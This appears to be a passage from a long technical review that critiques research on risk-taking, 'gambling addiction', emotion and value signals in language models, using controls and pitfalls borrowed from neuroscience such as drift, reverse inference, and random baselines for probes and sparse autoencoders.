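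Games that end in bankruptcy end with a low balance, so features that differ between these games and the others may reflect how much money is left. The team also tested over a thousand features, with only 30 trials per condition for each. Averaging the effects of only the features with the largest effects exaggerates the result, because features are more likely to be picked when chance has inflated their measured effects.

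The current version states that "the internal readout evidence is correlational" and bases its causal claim on the direction built from bets. It accounts for balance, compares steering with random directions, and sets some of its predictions and thresholds for success before the runs. It no longer presents individual features as controlling gambling, but it doesn't quite refute the earlier result, because setting one feature to an average is a different edit from adding a weighted sum of 200 features.

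LLaMA's bankruptcy rate also changed between versions of the paper, from 3% of the games used for the first version's SAE analysis to 36% of the slot-machine games in the current version. The earlier prompt told the model to be "rational and strategic" and always stated the odds, while the current basic prompt does neither. These differences in wording may explain the change, in which case neither rate is a good guide to LLaMA's general behaviour.

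News coverage kept the bolder story, so readers who know the study only from the coverage will have missed the change. Ynetnews' *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction* reported that researchers had found decision-making circuits "within the models" and could switch them to make the models stop or keep playing. The first version had examined only LLaMA's activations, and LLaMA was not one of the four models whose gambling it described. *AI Gambling Bot Study Shows Risks Of LLMs* combined two separate statements from that version, which made language models in general seem to reproduce gamblers' distortions through their "neural underpinnings". HackerNoon's summary called the second version's patching results "mechanistic proof". The paper's own wording lent itself to all three readings.

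### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Lee and colleagues now define "addiction-like" as a description of behaviour, based on signs that clinicians look for in gamblers. Even as a description, this is still a strong claim. According to Cleveland Clinic, a diagnosis of gambling disorder requires at least four signs within the past year. These signs include chasing losses, restlessness when trying to stop, lying about gambling, and damage to work or relationships. A model that plays a single game of a few dozen rounds and keeps nothing from it has no opportunity to show most of them.

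The models' response to advice also differs from addiction. People with a gambling problem often keep betting even though they know the odds are against them. Adding one instruction almost eliminated bankruptcy in Gemini and Gemma, which suggests that they had either failed to infer from the odds that they should stop or treated the prompt as a request to play. LLaMA is more troubling because it still went bankrupt in 47% of games when told that stopping at once was best.

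The models' explanations sometimes resemble a gambler's. Claude wrote in one game that it had seen "3 consecutive losses, which suggests a potential cold streak". When they could vary their bets, five of the six models wrote more often about recovering losses. But the prompt itself mentioned runs of losses, and the team counted such remarks with keyword rules that no human raters had checked. A model trained on human writing can give a gambler's reasons even if those reasons don't drive its bets. "Persistent betting at a loss" would describe the behaviour without implying a cause.

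It is harder to judge how far the internal results generalise, because they come from two small models released in 2024, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the results differ between them on several of the main points. Steering results were clearest in Gemma, which went bankrupt in only 5% of its slot-machine games with variable bets. LLaMA went bankrupt in 72% of such games, but its steering evidence is weaker, coming mainly from one dose and five random directions.

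## Adding risk, pain and emotion directions to a model

The direction that raised Gemma's slot-machine bets did not make the model choose riskier options in another game, so it probably controls stake size. Other researchers have tried to build directions for risk preference itself, for pain and pleasure, and for emotions such as fear. A direction for risk preference makes sense only if the model has a fairly stable attitude to risk. Experiments with described gambles can test this, because the prompt states the prizes and odds and the model has nothing to learn.

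### How stable a model's attitude to risk is

Many of these experiments use prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. Like the learning models for the Iowa task, it raises amounts of money to a power, here called σ, and multiplies losses by a loss-aversion weight, λ. A σ below 1 makes a player cautious about gains. The theory also converts each stated probability into a decision weight, using a third parameter, γ. When γ is below 1, as it usually is for people, small probabilities get too much weight.

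In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether prospect theory describes models at all. Seven models chose between a safer and a riskier lottery in 35 pairs, 256 times per pair. They called a fit reliable if the predicted choice rates were off by at most 0.20 on average and the pseudo-R², which measures improvement over guessing, was at least 0.10. The human figures come from an experiment by Tanaka and colleagues in Vietnam.

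| Player | σ | λ | γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.092 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.132 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.116 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.206 |
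| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.225 |

Llama and Qwen2.5-14B fail the test, and some models that pass have strange parameters. Qwen2.5-7B's λ means that losses hardly affect its choices, and its γ gives a 50% chance a weight of only about 13%. σ is also hard to interpret because the fitting method has no separate parameter for how consistently a model chooses. σ therefore reflects both consistency and caution, and its value would generally change if the researchers entered the same prizes in cents instead of dollars.

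The team then found the percentage each model treated as equivalent to phrases such as "highly likely", and replaced the numerical odds with those phrases. For most models σ stayed fairly stable, but λ and γ shifted more, and some estimates for smaller models reached the limit of the allowed range. A direction for loss aversion built from numerical prompts might therefore not describe the same model when the prompt gives the odds in words.

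*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the options, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who always takes the higher average payoff. For leading conversational models the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices often changed with the order of the options. Comparisons within families of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the split.

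Reasoning models thus come closest to a stable attitude to risk, but that attitude is nearly neutral. With explicit odds, the leading ones had fitted values of σ and γ between 0.81 and 0.87, where 1 would mean no distortion. A researcher looking for risk preference in such a model may find little except expected payoff. Conversational models deviate more from expected payoff, but their preferences change when two options swap places, so they are hard to capture with a single direction.

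Preferences can also depend on whether a model chooses between gambles or prices them. In a preregistered 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 chose between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. In separate requests, they gave a selling price for each. The models often chose the likely prize but gave the unlikely one a higher price, a reversal that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people in the 1970s.

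Let c be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble and q the share of price comparisons that do. The chance that one choice and one comparison disagree is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q.

The answers disagreed an average of 48% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31% at the highest. Random answers would also disagree half of the time, so the gap between c and q is more informative, because it is the least disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce. The gap averaged 34% at the lowest settings and 27% at the highest. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain the reversals, which become less common with more reasoning but don't disappear.

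### Directions built from choices, prices and words

If choosing between gambles and pricing them give different rankings, they may also give different directions. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) tried both in Gemma-2-9B, using gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying odds.

To measure preference from choices, they had Gemma pick one of two gambles, kept the winner, and paired it with a new random gamble, 3,000 times in all. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for sampling from an unknown distribution. If each gamble z has an attractiveness π(z), and Gemma picks a new gamble z′ over z with probability π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)), then in the long run the chain visits each gamble in proportion to its attractiveness. To measure preference from prices, they asked Gemma how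 much of a $100 budget it would pay to play each gamble.

They next recorded Gemma's activations while it judged how appealing each gamble was. They fitted one regression to predict the choice-based preference from these activations and another to predict the price-based preference, and used each regression's weights as a steering direction. They computed a third direction from words alone, by taking the average activations for 20 words such as "danger" and "gamble" and subtracting the average for 19 words such as "safety" and "guarantee".

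The test was four choices between a gamble and a sure amount, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a certain $3,000. Adding the choice-based or price-based direction made Gemma more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made Gemma less likely to. The word-based direction had little effect. Zhu and colleagues give the size of these shifts only in a graph. For each direction, the graph uses the layer that worked best on these same four choices, so it shows each method's best result.

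The result with words may be weak partly because the word lists put "loss" with the risky words and "gain" with the safe ones, so the resulting direction mixes risk with bad outcomes. The other two directions have a similar problem because π measures how attractive a gamble is, which also depends on how much it pays. A certain $50 and an even chance of $0 or $100 have the same average payoff but differ in risk. A certain $100 is more attractive than either and carries no risk. A direction that predicts attractiveness could therefore represent expected payoff, and adding it might make the gamble look better without making Gemma more tolerant of risk. One way to isolate risk is to subtract the part of the preference explained by expected payoff before fitting the regression.

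The choice-based and price-based directions also differ in much of the network. Their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1, close to zero at layer 10, and 0.64 at layer 41. The gambles and activations were the same for both, so the difference comes from how the researchers measured preference. We might expect this if Gemma, like the four newer models, ranks gambles differently when it prices them than when it chooses between them.

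Both directions changed choices most at layer 39 of 42, close to the output, where a direction might simply favour one of the answer letters. The published sample prompt lists the gamble as option A, and Zhu and colleagues don't describe a version of the test with the options swapped. If the gamble was always option A, a direction that favoured the letter A would look like a preference for risk.

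In a second test, Gemma rated the riskiness of 150 everyday activities from 1 to 7, so answer letters cannot explain the results. Steering changed these ratings too, but the choice-based direction now worked best at layer 8. Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate direction at each layer, so different vectors worked best for ratings and choices.

The choice result did not replicate in the second model, the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which took the gamble every time regardless of steering. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, but that explains only why adding a direction could not increase gambling. Subtracting it should still have reduced gambling.

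They also report no tests with random directions of the same size. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes this control. Adding a preference vector to the description of one task and subtracting it from the description of another controlled which task the model chose, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The experiment presented the tasks in both orders.

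If a direction controls risk-taking, adding it and subtracting it should have opposite effects on a model's bets. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found no such reversal in Gemma. The paper looked for the realization effect, the tendency of people to take more risk after paper losses than after losses they have settled. The experimenters built a direction at layer 18 from the contrast between the two situations. Adding it at four strengths left the median bet unchanged and raised the average slightly, and subtracting it also raised the average.

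### Pain, pleasure and the output tokens

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, used a simpler choice to look for valence, meaning how good or bad something is, inside Gemma-2-9B. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points, but the prompt may attach pain to choosing 3 or pleasure to choosing 2. The prompt gives the intensity of the pain or pleasure as either a rating from 1 to 10 or a phrase such as "very mild".

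Without pain or pleasure, Gemma chose 3 in all 50 trials. When 3 carried a pain rating, Gemma avoided it in all 498 valid replies, whether the rating was 1 or 10. When 2 carried a pleasure rating, Gemma chose 2 in 98% of valid replies. When the pleasure was described in words instead, it chose 2 only once in 400. If Gemma were weighing pleasure against a point, "intense" pleasure should have influenced its choice at least as much as a rating of 1. Gemma may have been responding to the number itself, perhaps as though it were extra points.

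Bianco and Shiller's linear probe separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, from the first layers onwards. This result is weak because every prompt contains the word "pain" or "pleasure", so counting words should separate them perfectly too. Their word-count baseline reached an AUC of only 0.74, which suggests a fault in the baseline. They also tested the probe on the same prompts they had fitted it to. There were only 36 of these, made from ten ratings and eight phrases for each of pain and pleasure. Each activation vector has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe can separate almost any labelling of so few examples.

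Other probes predicted the pain rating fairly well, with an R² of up to 0.81. But Gemma avoided even the mildest pain, so the pain's intensity did not affect which number it chose.

To test whether pleasure and pain activations influence the model's output, Bianco and Shiller averaged the activations for pleasure prompts, subtracted the average for pain prompts, and added the resulting direction at the last token in layer 15. They measured the margin, which is the score of the output token "2" minus the score of "3". For comparison, they added a direction made from the model's output weights for those two tokens.

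| Direction | Margin, nothing added | Margin at dose +200 | Margin at dose −200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | 1.25 | 2.19 | −0.31 |
| Output token "2" minus "3" | 1.25 | 51.06 | −57.94 |

The second direction looks far more powerful, but it had to be. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final vector h by a set of weights for that token. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the margin is

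score of "2" − score of "3" = h · (u₂ − u₃),

where u₂ and u₃ are the weights for the two tokens. Adding a vector that points along u₂ − u₃ raises the margin by the length of the addition times the length of u₂ − u₃. This would happen just as well in a prompt about train times. Later layers can alter a vector that enters at layer 15, but the table shows that much of its effect reached the output. Bianco and Shiller rightly call this a sanity check. It confirms that they edited the right place and measured the right tokens, and contains no information about pain or pleasure.

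The output direction is also a poor standard for judging the valence direction, since hardly any natural signal would affect the margin so directly. Between the answers 2 and 3 alone, the first row of the table corresponds to a 78% chance of choosing 2 with nothing added, 90% at the highest dose and 42% at the lowest. These changes are noticeable, but small doses did almost nothing, and the same kind of edit at layer 13 had the reverse effect. Random directions at a dose of 200 might shift the margin by a similar amount, and Bianco and Shiller do not report trying any.

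Replacing the whole layer 15 vector at the last token with the average for pain or for pleasure left the margin at exactly 1.25. The later layers may have used information about the relevant words from earlier positions in the prompt. Bianco and Shiller examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so a valence signal could still affect the choice in later layers. The distinction they found between pain and pleasure is easy to detect in the model's activations, but it has at most a modest influence on the choice where they tested it.

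### Emotion vectors and preferences between activities

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a larger model and a better set of comparisons. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they built vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, and the team averaged its activations over each set of stories. They then subtracted the average across all emotions and removed the main patterns that also occur in neutral text.

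Tests showed that the emotion vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. The vectors' activity changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. The pain and pleasure prompts don't allow this check because the key word differs between them.

To connect the vectors with preferences, the team asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Scores ranged from 583 for helping to defraud elderly people to at least 2,465 for being trusted with something important. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector lower (−0.74).

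The team then added vectors to the words describing half of the activities, leaving the other half unchanged. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 raises the chance of beating an equally rated activity from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it to 15%.

The most convincing evidence comes from repeating this with 35 emotion vectors, all at the same strength. The more closely a vector had tracked preference in the first experiment, the more it changed preference when added, with a correlation of 0.85. General disruption would not produce this pattern, because every vector disturbed the network by a similar amount. The comparison therefore largely substitutes for a random-direction control.

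It is less clear what the vectors change. The team added them to the description of an activity, so the "blissful" vector may have made the activity seem more pleasant, as extra adjectives would. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no persistent emotional state in the activations. The vectors reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point. The team stresses that the vectors do not imply that Claude feels anything.

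### Fear and loss aversion

*Sparks of Rationality* by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) examines whether emotion vectors also affect gambles. The team induced emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, in two ways. They either prompted the model to act as if it felt an emotion such as fear, or added a vector, built from a dataset of emotional and neutral text, at layers 25 and 26.

With no emotion added, Qwen3 mostly took a gamble when its average payoff beat the sure amount and refused it otherwise. With a fear prompt, it almost never gambled. The fear vector had a milder effect, and the model still gambled more often as the average payoff improved. Anger made it gamble more. The opposite effects of fear and anger partly control for general disruption of the model, but the main results include no random vectors.

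To measure loss aversion, Tak and colleagues offered even chances of gaining G or losing L and fitted the line along which the model accepts half of the time:

G = fee + λL

The parameter λ measures loss aversion, the extra gain required for the model to accept each extra dollar of possible loss. The fee is a fixed amount required for it to accept any loss. Unsteered Qwen3 showed little loss aversion. Adding the fear vector produced a positive fee, which the team interprets as greater sensitivity to losses.

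However, a player can demand a fee to gamble without weighing losses more heavily than gains. With a λ of 2 and no fee, a player wants $20 to risk $10 and $200 to risk $100. With a λ of 1 and a fee of $10, the player wants $20 and $110. The fee alone is therefore evidence that the fear vector makes Qwen3 reluctant to accept these bets, but not that it makes the model loss-averse. The fear prompt gives no estimate because the model rejected every bet.

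The written reasoning of a larger version, Qwen3-8B, also shows how steering can change a choice by confusing the model. The model was asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. With a strong fear vector, it wrote that it was shaking and repeatedly lost track of whether it should name the better or the worse option, then answered $100 today. With a fear prompt, it reasoned about what a frightened person would do and gave the same answer, so the two cases can't be distinguished by counting choices alone.

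### An imitation of somatic markers

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) applied emotion vectors to the somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily reactions help people act on what they know about their options. In Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, Glover found 310 SAE features at layer 22 that responded to emotional texts but not to neutral ones.

When the model reads about an experience, the method stores a vector made from the 50 features that most distinguish that experience from others. When a later prompt resembles the experience, judged by features at layer 7, the method adds the stored vector, which Glover calls an "echo", at layer 22. The published formula selects from all 16,384 features, not just the 310 emotional ones, so an echo may carry some of the experience's content as well as its emotion.

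In the decision test, the model chose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. In the four conditions, it had no memory of the paths, a written summary, the echo, or both the summary and the echo. Glover compares the model with only the summary to a patient with ventromedial damage, who knows which option is bad but lacks the emotional signal, and the model with both to a healthy person. Each condition has 40 valid replies, 20 with the blue path listed first and 20 with the red path first. The figures for the red-first replies are inferred from the totals.

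| What the model received | Good choices, blue path first | Good choices, red path first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Echo only | – | – | 9 of 40 (22%) |
| Summary only | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 21 of 40 (52%) |
| Summary and echo | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 32 of 40 (80%) |

The rise from 52% to 80% is statistically significant, but all of it comes from trials with the blue path first. With the summary alone, the model nearly always picked whichever path came first. This bias has little in common with the behaviour of a patient who understands the risk and ignores it. Adding the echo to the summary seems to have reduced the bias.

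Glover's larger claim is that the echo amplifies knowledge. For that to be true, the echo must help more with the summary than without it. The gain was 27.5 percentage points with the summary and 2.5 without. The 25-point difference has a standard error of about 14, so 40 replies per condition are too few to establish the claim.

The excluded replies are another problem. Glover tried a range of strengths on this same task and chose one at which good choices rose from 15% to 67%. At that strength, the echo also turned about half of the outputs into unrelated stories. If those were the replies that Glover left out, the 32 good choices came from about 80 attempts, a success rate of 40%. The echo might have improved the model's decisions, or it might have produced more unrelated stories in cases where the model would otherwise have chosen the blue path.

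Glover reports no random vectors in the decision test and no echoes of the wrong emotion. The echo alone barely changed the choices, which suggests that it didn't simply push the model towards red or make its answers random. But a random vector might also weaken the habit of picking the first option and let the summary have more influence. If a joyful echo worked as well as a fearful one, emotion would not explain the effect either.

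Even with these controls, the test would differ from the Iowa task that inspired it. Glover's model is told plainly that one path was bad, then makes a single choice. It receives no rewards, and the bad path has no appeal to offset its dangers. The test therefore measures whether a model acts on a warning. The Iowa task also measures whether players can learn from their own wins and losses that the tempting decks are the bad ones.

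Models respond differently to stated odds than to observed outcomes. Ge and colleagues also showed their models lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes in place of stated probabilities. With these lists, leading conversational models moved much further from the choice with the higher average payoff, while leading reasoning models changed less. Some of this shift may be a sensible response to chance, since a gamble that wins 70% of the time can easily win 15 times out of 20. Many models did better with the longer lists. The lists did not require models to decide which option to sample next.

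To imitate the somatic marker hypothesis more closely, an experimenter could let the model play the decks, store a vector after each heavy penalty, and add that vector whenever the model evaluates the same deck again. Vectors from the other decks and random vectors of the same size would serve as controls. The prediction is that only the deck's own vector would make the model leave a bad deck sooner than it does with the written record of the game alone.

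## Checks on the methods, and how models differ from brains

Several of the steering experiments had no random directions for comparison, and the searches for value signals seldom included a system known to contain none. Neuroscientists adopted such tests after mistakes of their own. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because they had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models now has the same problem, and that correcting for multiple tests won't be enough to fix it.

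### Slow drift that looks like value

In a learning task, estimates of value change slowly because each result moves them only part of the way toward it. Many other things do too, such as an animal's fatigue, the position of an electrode or the length of a prompt. Two slowly changing series often correlate by chance, and standard significance tests underestimate how often because they treat each trial as independent evidence.

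In the 80-trial reversal task, the odds swap after trial 40. Once a player has learned the odds, the first option is worth about 0.8 before the swap and 0.2 after it. A language model feature that merely counts trials, rising by the same amount each time, would have a correlation of −0.87 with the first option's value, even though it contains nothing about reward. If the 80 trials were independent, a correlation this strong would almost never occur by chance (t is about −15). But the odds swap only once, so the game in effect offers a single comparison between the trials before the swap and those after it.

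Real recordings have the same problem. *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) found that the firing rates of about 70% of some 40,000 mouse neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin or Ethereum.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined whether drift could explain the well-known finding that neurons in the striatum represent the values of individual actions. They simulated a Q-learner that chose between two options for about 174 trials while the odds changed from block to block. They then applied the standard test, which counts a neuron as an action-value neuron if its firing correlates significantly with the value of exactly one option.

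| Neurons tested | Passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, following one option's value | 42% |
| Simulated, drifting at random | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex, unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, unrelated experiment | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, compared with values from unrelated simulations | 43% |
| Expected by chance | just under 10% |

Neurons whose activity simply drifted over time passed the test for value coding as often as real value neurons. Doubling the number of blocks did not help, because the threshold for significance falls as trials accumulate, even though the trials still depend on one another.

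One remedy is to compare each neuron's activity with the values from its own session and with those from other sessions. A neuron that only drifts should match the values from other sessions just as well as those from its own. This permutation test identified 29% of the simulated value neurons and misclassified drifting neurons only at the chance rate. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied it to earlier recordings from the rat basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The share of neurons classified as action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

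Another remedy is to change the task so that each trial uses one of four colours, in random order, and each colour has its own fixed odds. The true odds then jump from trial to trial, so there is no slowly changing series for a drifting neuron to match. In simulations with this design, the test identified 59% of the value neurons and mistook 8.5% of the drifting neurons for value neurons, about the rate expected by chance.

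### Value or preference

Even a neuron that does follow the task may represent something other than value. A player can learn which option to prefer without estimating what either is worth. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such a player with a single number W:

probability of choosing option 1: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

after each trial: W ← W + α(2R − 1)(a − P)

R is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a is 1 if the player chose option 1 and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.17 and W at zero, choosing option 1 and winning raises W by 0.085 and P from 50% to about 52%. The player never computes an expected reward, yet 38% of simulated neurons that followed P were misclassified as action-value neurons. This happened because P correlates with both options' values, in opposite directions, and noise often hides one of the two correlations.

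To distinguish value from preference, researchers can test whether a neuron's activity correlates with the sum and the difference of the two options' values. The activity of a neuron that tracks one option's value should correlate with both, whereas that of a neuron that tracks preference should correlate only with the difference. This test works only if the odds make the sum and the difference vary independently.

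| Task | Odds of option 1 / option 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reversal | 80% / 20% | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Ordinary reversal | 20% / 80% | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein | 10% / 50% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein | 90% / 50% | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein | 50% / 90% | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein | 50% / 10% | 0.6 | +0.4 |

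In the ordinary reversal task, the two options' odds of reward always sum to 1, so once a player has learned the odds, an option's value can't be distinguished from a preference for it. A probe that predicts Q in a language model playing this game may only be detecting which option the model is about to choose. With the other four pairs of odds in random order, requiring both correlations classified 32% of the simulated value neurons as value neurons, along with 5% of the preference neurons and 0.2% of the drifting ones.

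### Replies from neuroscientists

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, reanalysed their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They first simulated neurons whose activity did not depend on value but had about as much dependence between neighbouring trials as that of the real neurons. The standard test wrongly classed just over 10% of them as encoding value, about twice the chance rate in this analysis and a much smaller excess than Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found. However, the dependence in the simulated neurons fades within about ten trials, while the blocks lasted about 40, so the simulation may miss the slowest drift.

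The team then applied four stricter tests to the rat recordings. Two replaced the animal's behaviour with behaviour from other sessions or from simulations. The other two scrambled the neural recordings while preserving how much they varied at each timescale. Most of the tests still found action-value signals in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. The comparison with other sessions found fewer signals, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex.

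Shin and colleagues argue that comparing sessions can be too strict a test. In their task, the better side changed at every block and blocks had similar lengths, so values in different sessions rose and fell together. The problem is worst in the 80-trial game if the swap always happens at trial 40, because a real value signal then also matches the values from other games and the test can't detect it. Varying the time of the swap fixes this.

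They also found that most value-related neurons responded to several quantities. Depending on the area, between 0% and 23% of the neurons that responded to an option's value did not also track the sum or the difference. Searching for one neuron per option may therefore miss value information that is present.

Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, recorded 5,109 neurons while mice did a reversal task in which the reward was stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Compared with baselines that preserved slow changes, 20.2% of neurons in the striatum encoded action value. The share was lowest, at 13.6%, in the nucleus accumbens, one of the two areas whose recordings Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had reanalysed. But learning models with and without action values fitted the mice's choices equally well,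 and the team used Q-learning, which has action values, for convenience. The striatum therefore very probably carries signals related to value, but whether they represent value or preference remains partly open.

### A chip with known workings

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers fully understand, a processor from early home computers and the Atari game console. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any of another 1,565 had no effect, and removing some of the others stopped only one game. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong does a simple job that the game happens to need, such as part of an addition, but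 by the usual logic of lesion studies it would count as a Donkey Kong transistor.

Recording the chip's activity was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording found that the switching rates of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five they present as examples have no direct role in setting that brightness. They also reduced the chip's activity to six components, some of which closely followed its clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information.

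A feature whose removal lowers a language model's winnings could have a more general function than tracking value, like the transistors that Donkey Kong needed to run. Llama 3 70B earned less without its TD-error feature, but we could interpret that result better if we also knew how well Llama did arithmetic or copied from its prompt without the feature. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains are not processors and that large brains have far more specialised parts. They also think that lesions would be easier to interpret if a task required only one kind of computation. The Iowa task involves memory, arithmetic and reversal as well as value.

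### From an active region to a mental process

Researchers often interpret activity in the striatum during gambling tasks as a sign of reward. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process is taking place because a brain region that was active in earlier studies of that process is active now. In one of his examples, researchers saw more activity in the striatum when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

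The strength of such an argument depends on how selective the region is:

odds after seeing activity = odds before × P(active, given the process) / P(active, without the process)

Poldrack used a database of imaging results to estimate these probabilities for language and Broca's area, a region long associated with language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The ratio of these rates is about 2.3, so activity in the area would raise a 50% estimate that language was involved to 69%. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. The ratio was higher for smaller regions, at 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide compared with 1.7 for one 40 mm wide.

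The same argument applies to labels such as "dopamine neuron" or "risky feature" in language models, where selectivity is much easier to measure than in brains. An experimenter can run a model on thousands of texts unrelated to gambling and count how often the supposed risk feature becomes active. If it is also active on recipes and legal contracts, its activity during a bet is weak evidence that the model is representing risk.

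### Random baselines for probes and sparse autoencoders

A flexible probe can learn to produce the right labels even if the model's activations do not represent the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this with a control task. In work on parts of speech, for example, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe can do well on these labels only by learning them itself. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

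*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that the control task is too unlike the real problem to be a good one. In real language "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise words.

The same objection applies to value. A probe may do better on value than on random labels merely because value changes slowly from trial to trial, and a smooth series is easier to match than one that jumps. The slot-machine study's shuffled labels had this weakness, although the team also removed the effects of balance and round number. A value series from another game is a better control because it is as smooth as the real one.

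Another baseline is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test of a randomised version of BERT, an older language model, on 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe still predicted better than chance whether the reviews were positive, because even random weights preserve some information about which words are in the text. A gambling prompt lists every win and loss, so a probe should recover some information about value from an untrained network too. Only the trained network's improvement over this baseline is evidence that training produced a representation of value.

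Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also need such comparisons. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. They found mainly the most common features, so SAEs might easily miss a signal that appears only after a rare, heavy penalty.

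The team also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of their parts random, and compared them with fully trained ones.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results show that good scores do not establish that an SAE has found a model's own features, but not that trained features are as arbitrary as random ones. In one of the baselines, each feature's direction could move until its cosine with its random starting direction fell to 0.8. It could then have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start, so the SAE could still learn a good deal.

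The natural comparison for the TD-error feature in Llama is the best match to TD error in an SAE with fixed random directions, trained on the same activations. The search is also large enough to produce matches by chance, since about 164 of 16,384 features would pass a 1% threshold even without any drift.

### Checks for a gambling study of a model

Together, these results suggest a set of checks for anyone who looks for value or risk inside a language model.

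| Check | What the experimenter does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched games | Compares activations with values from other games of the same length | Slow drift |
| Swapped rewards | Keeps the choices in the prompt but replaces the rewards with another game's | A signal that follows choices alone |
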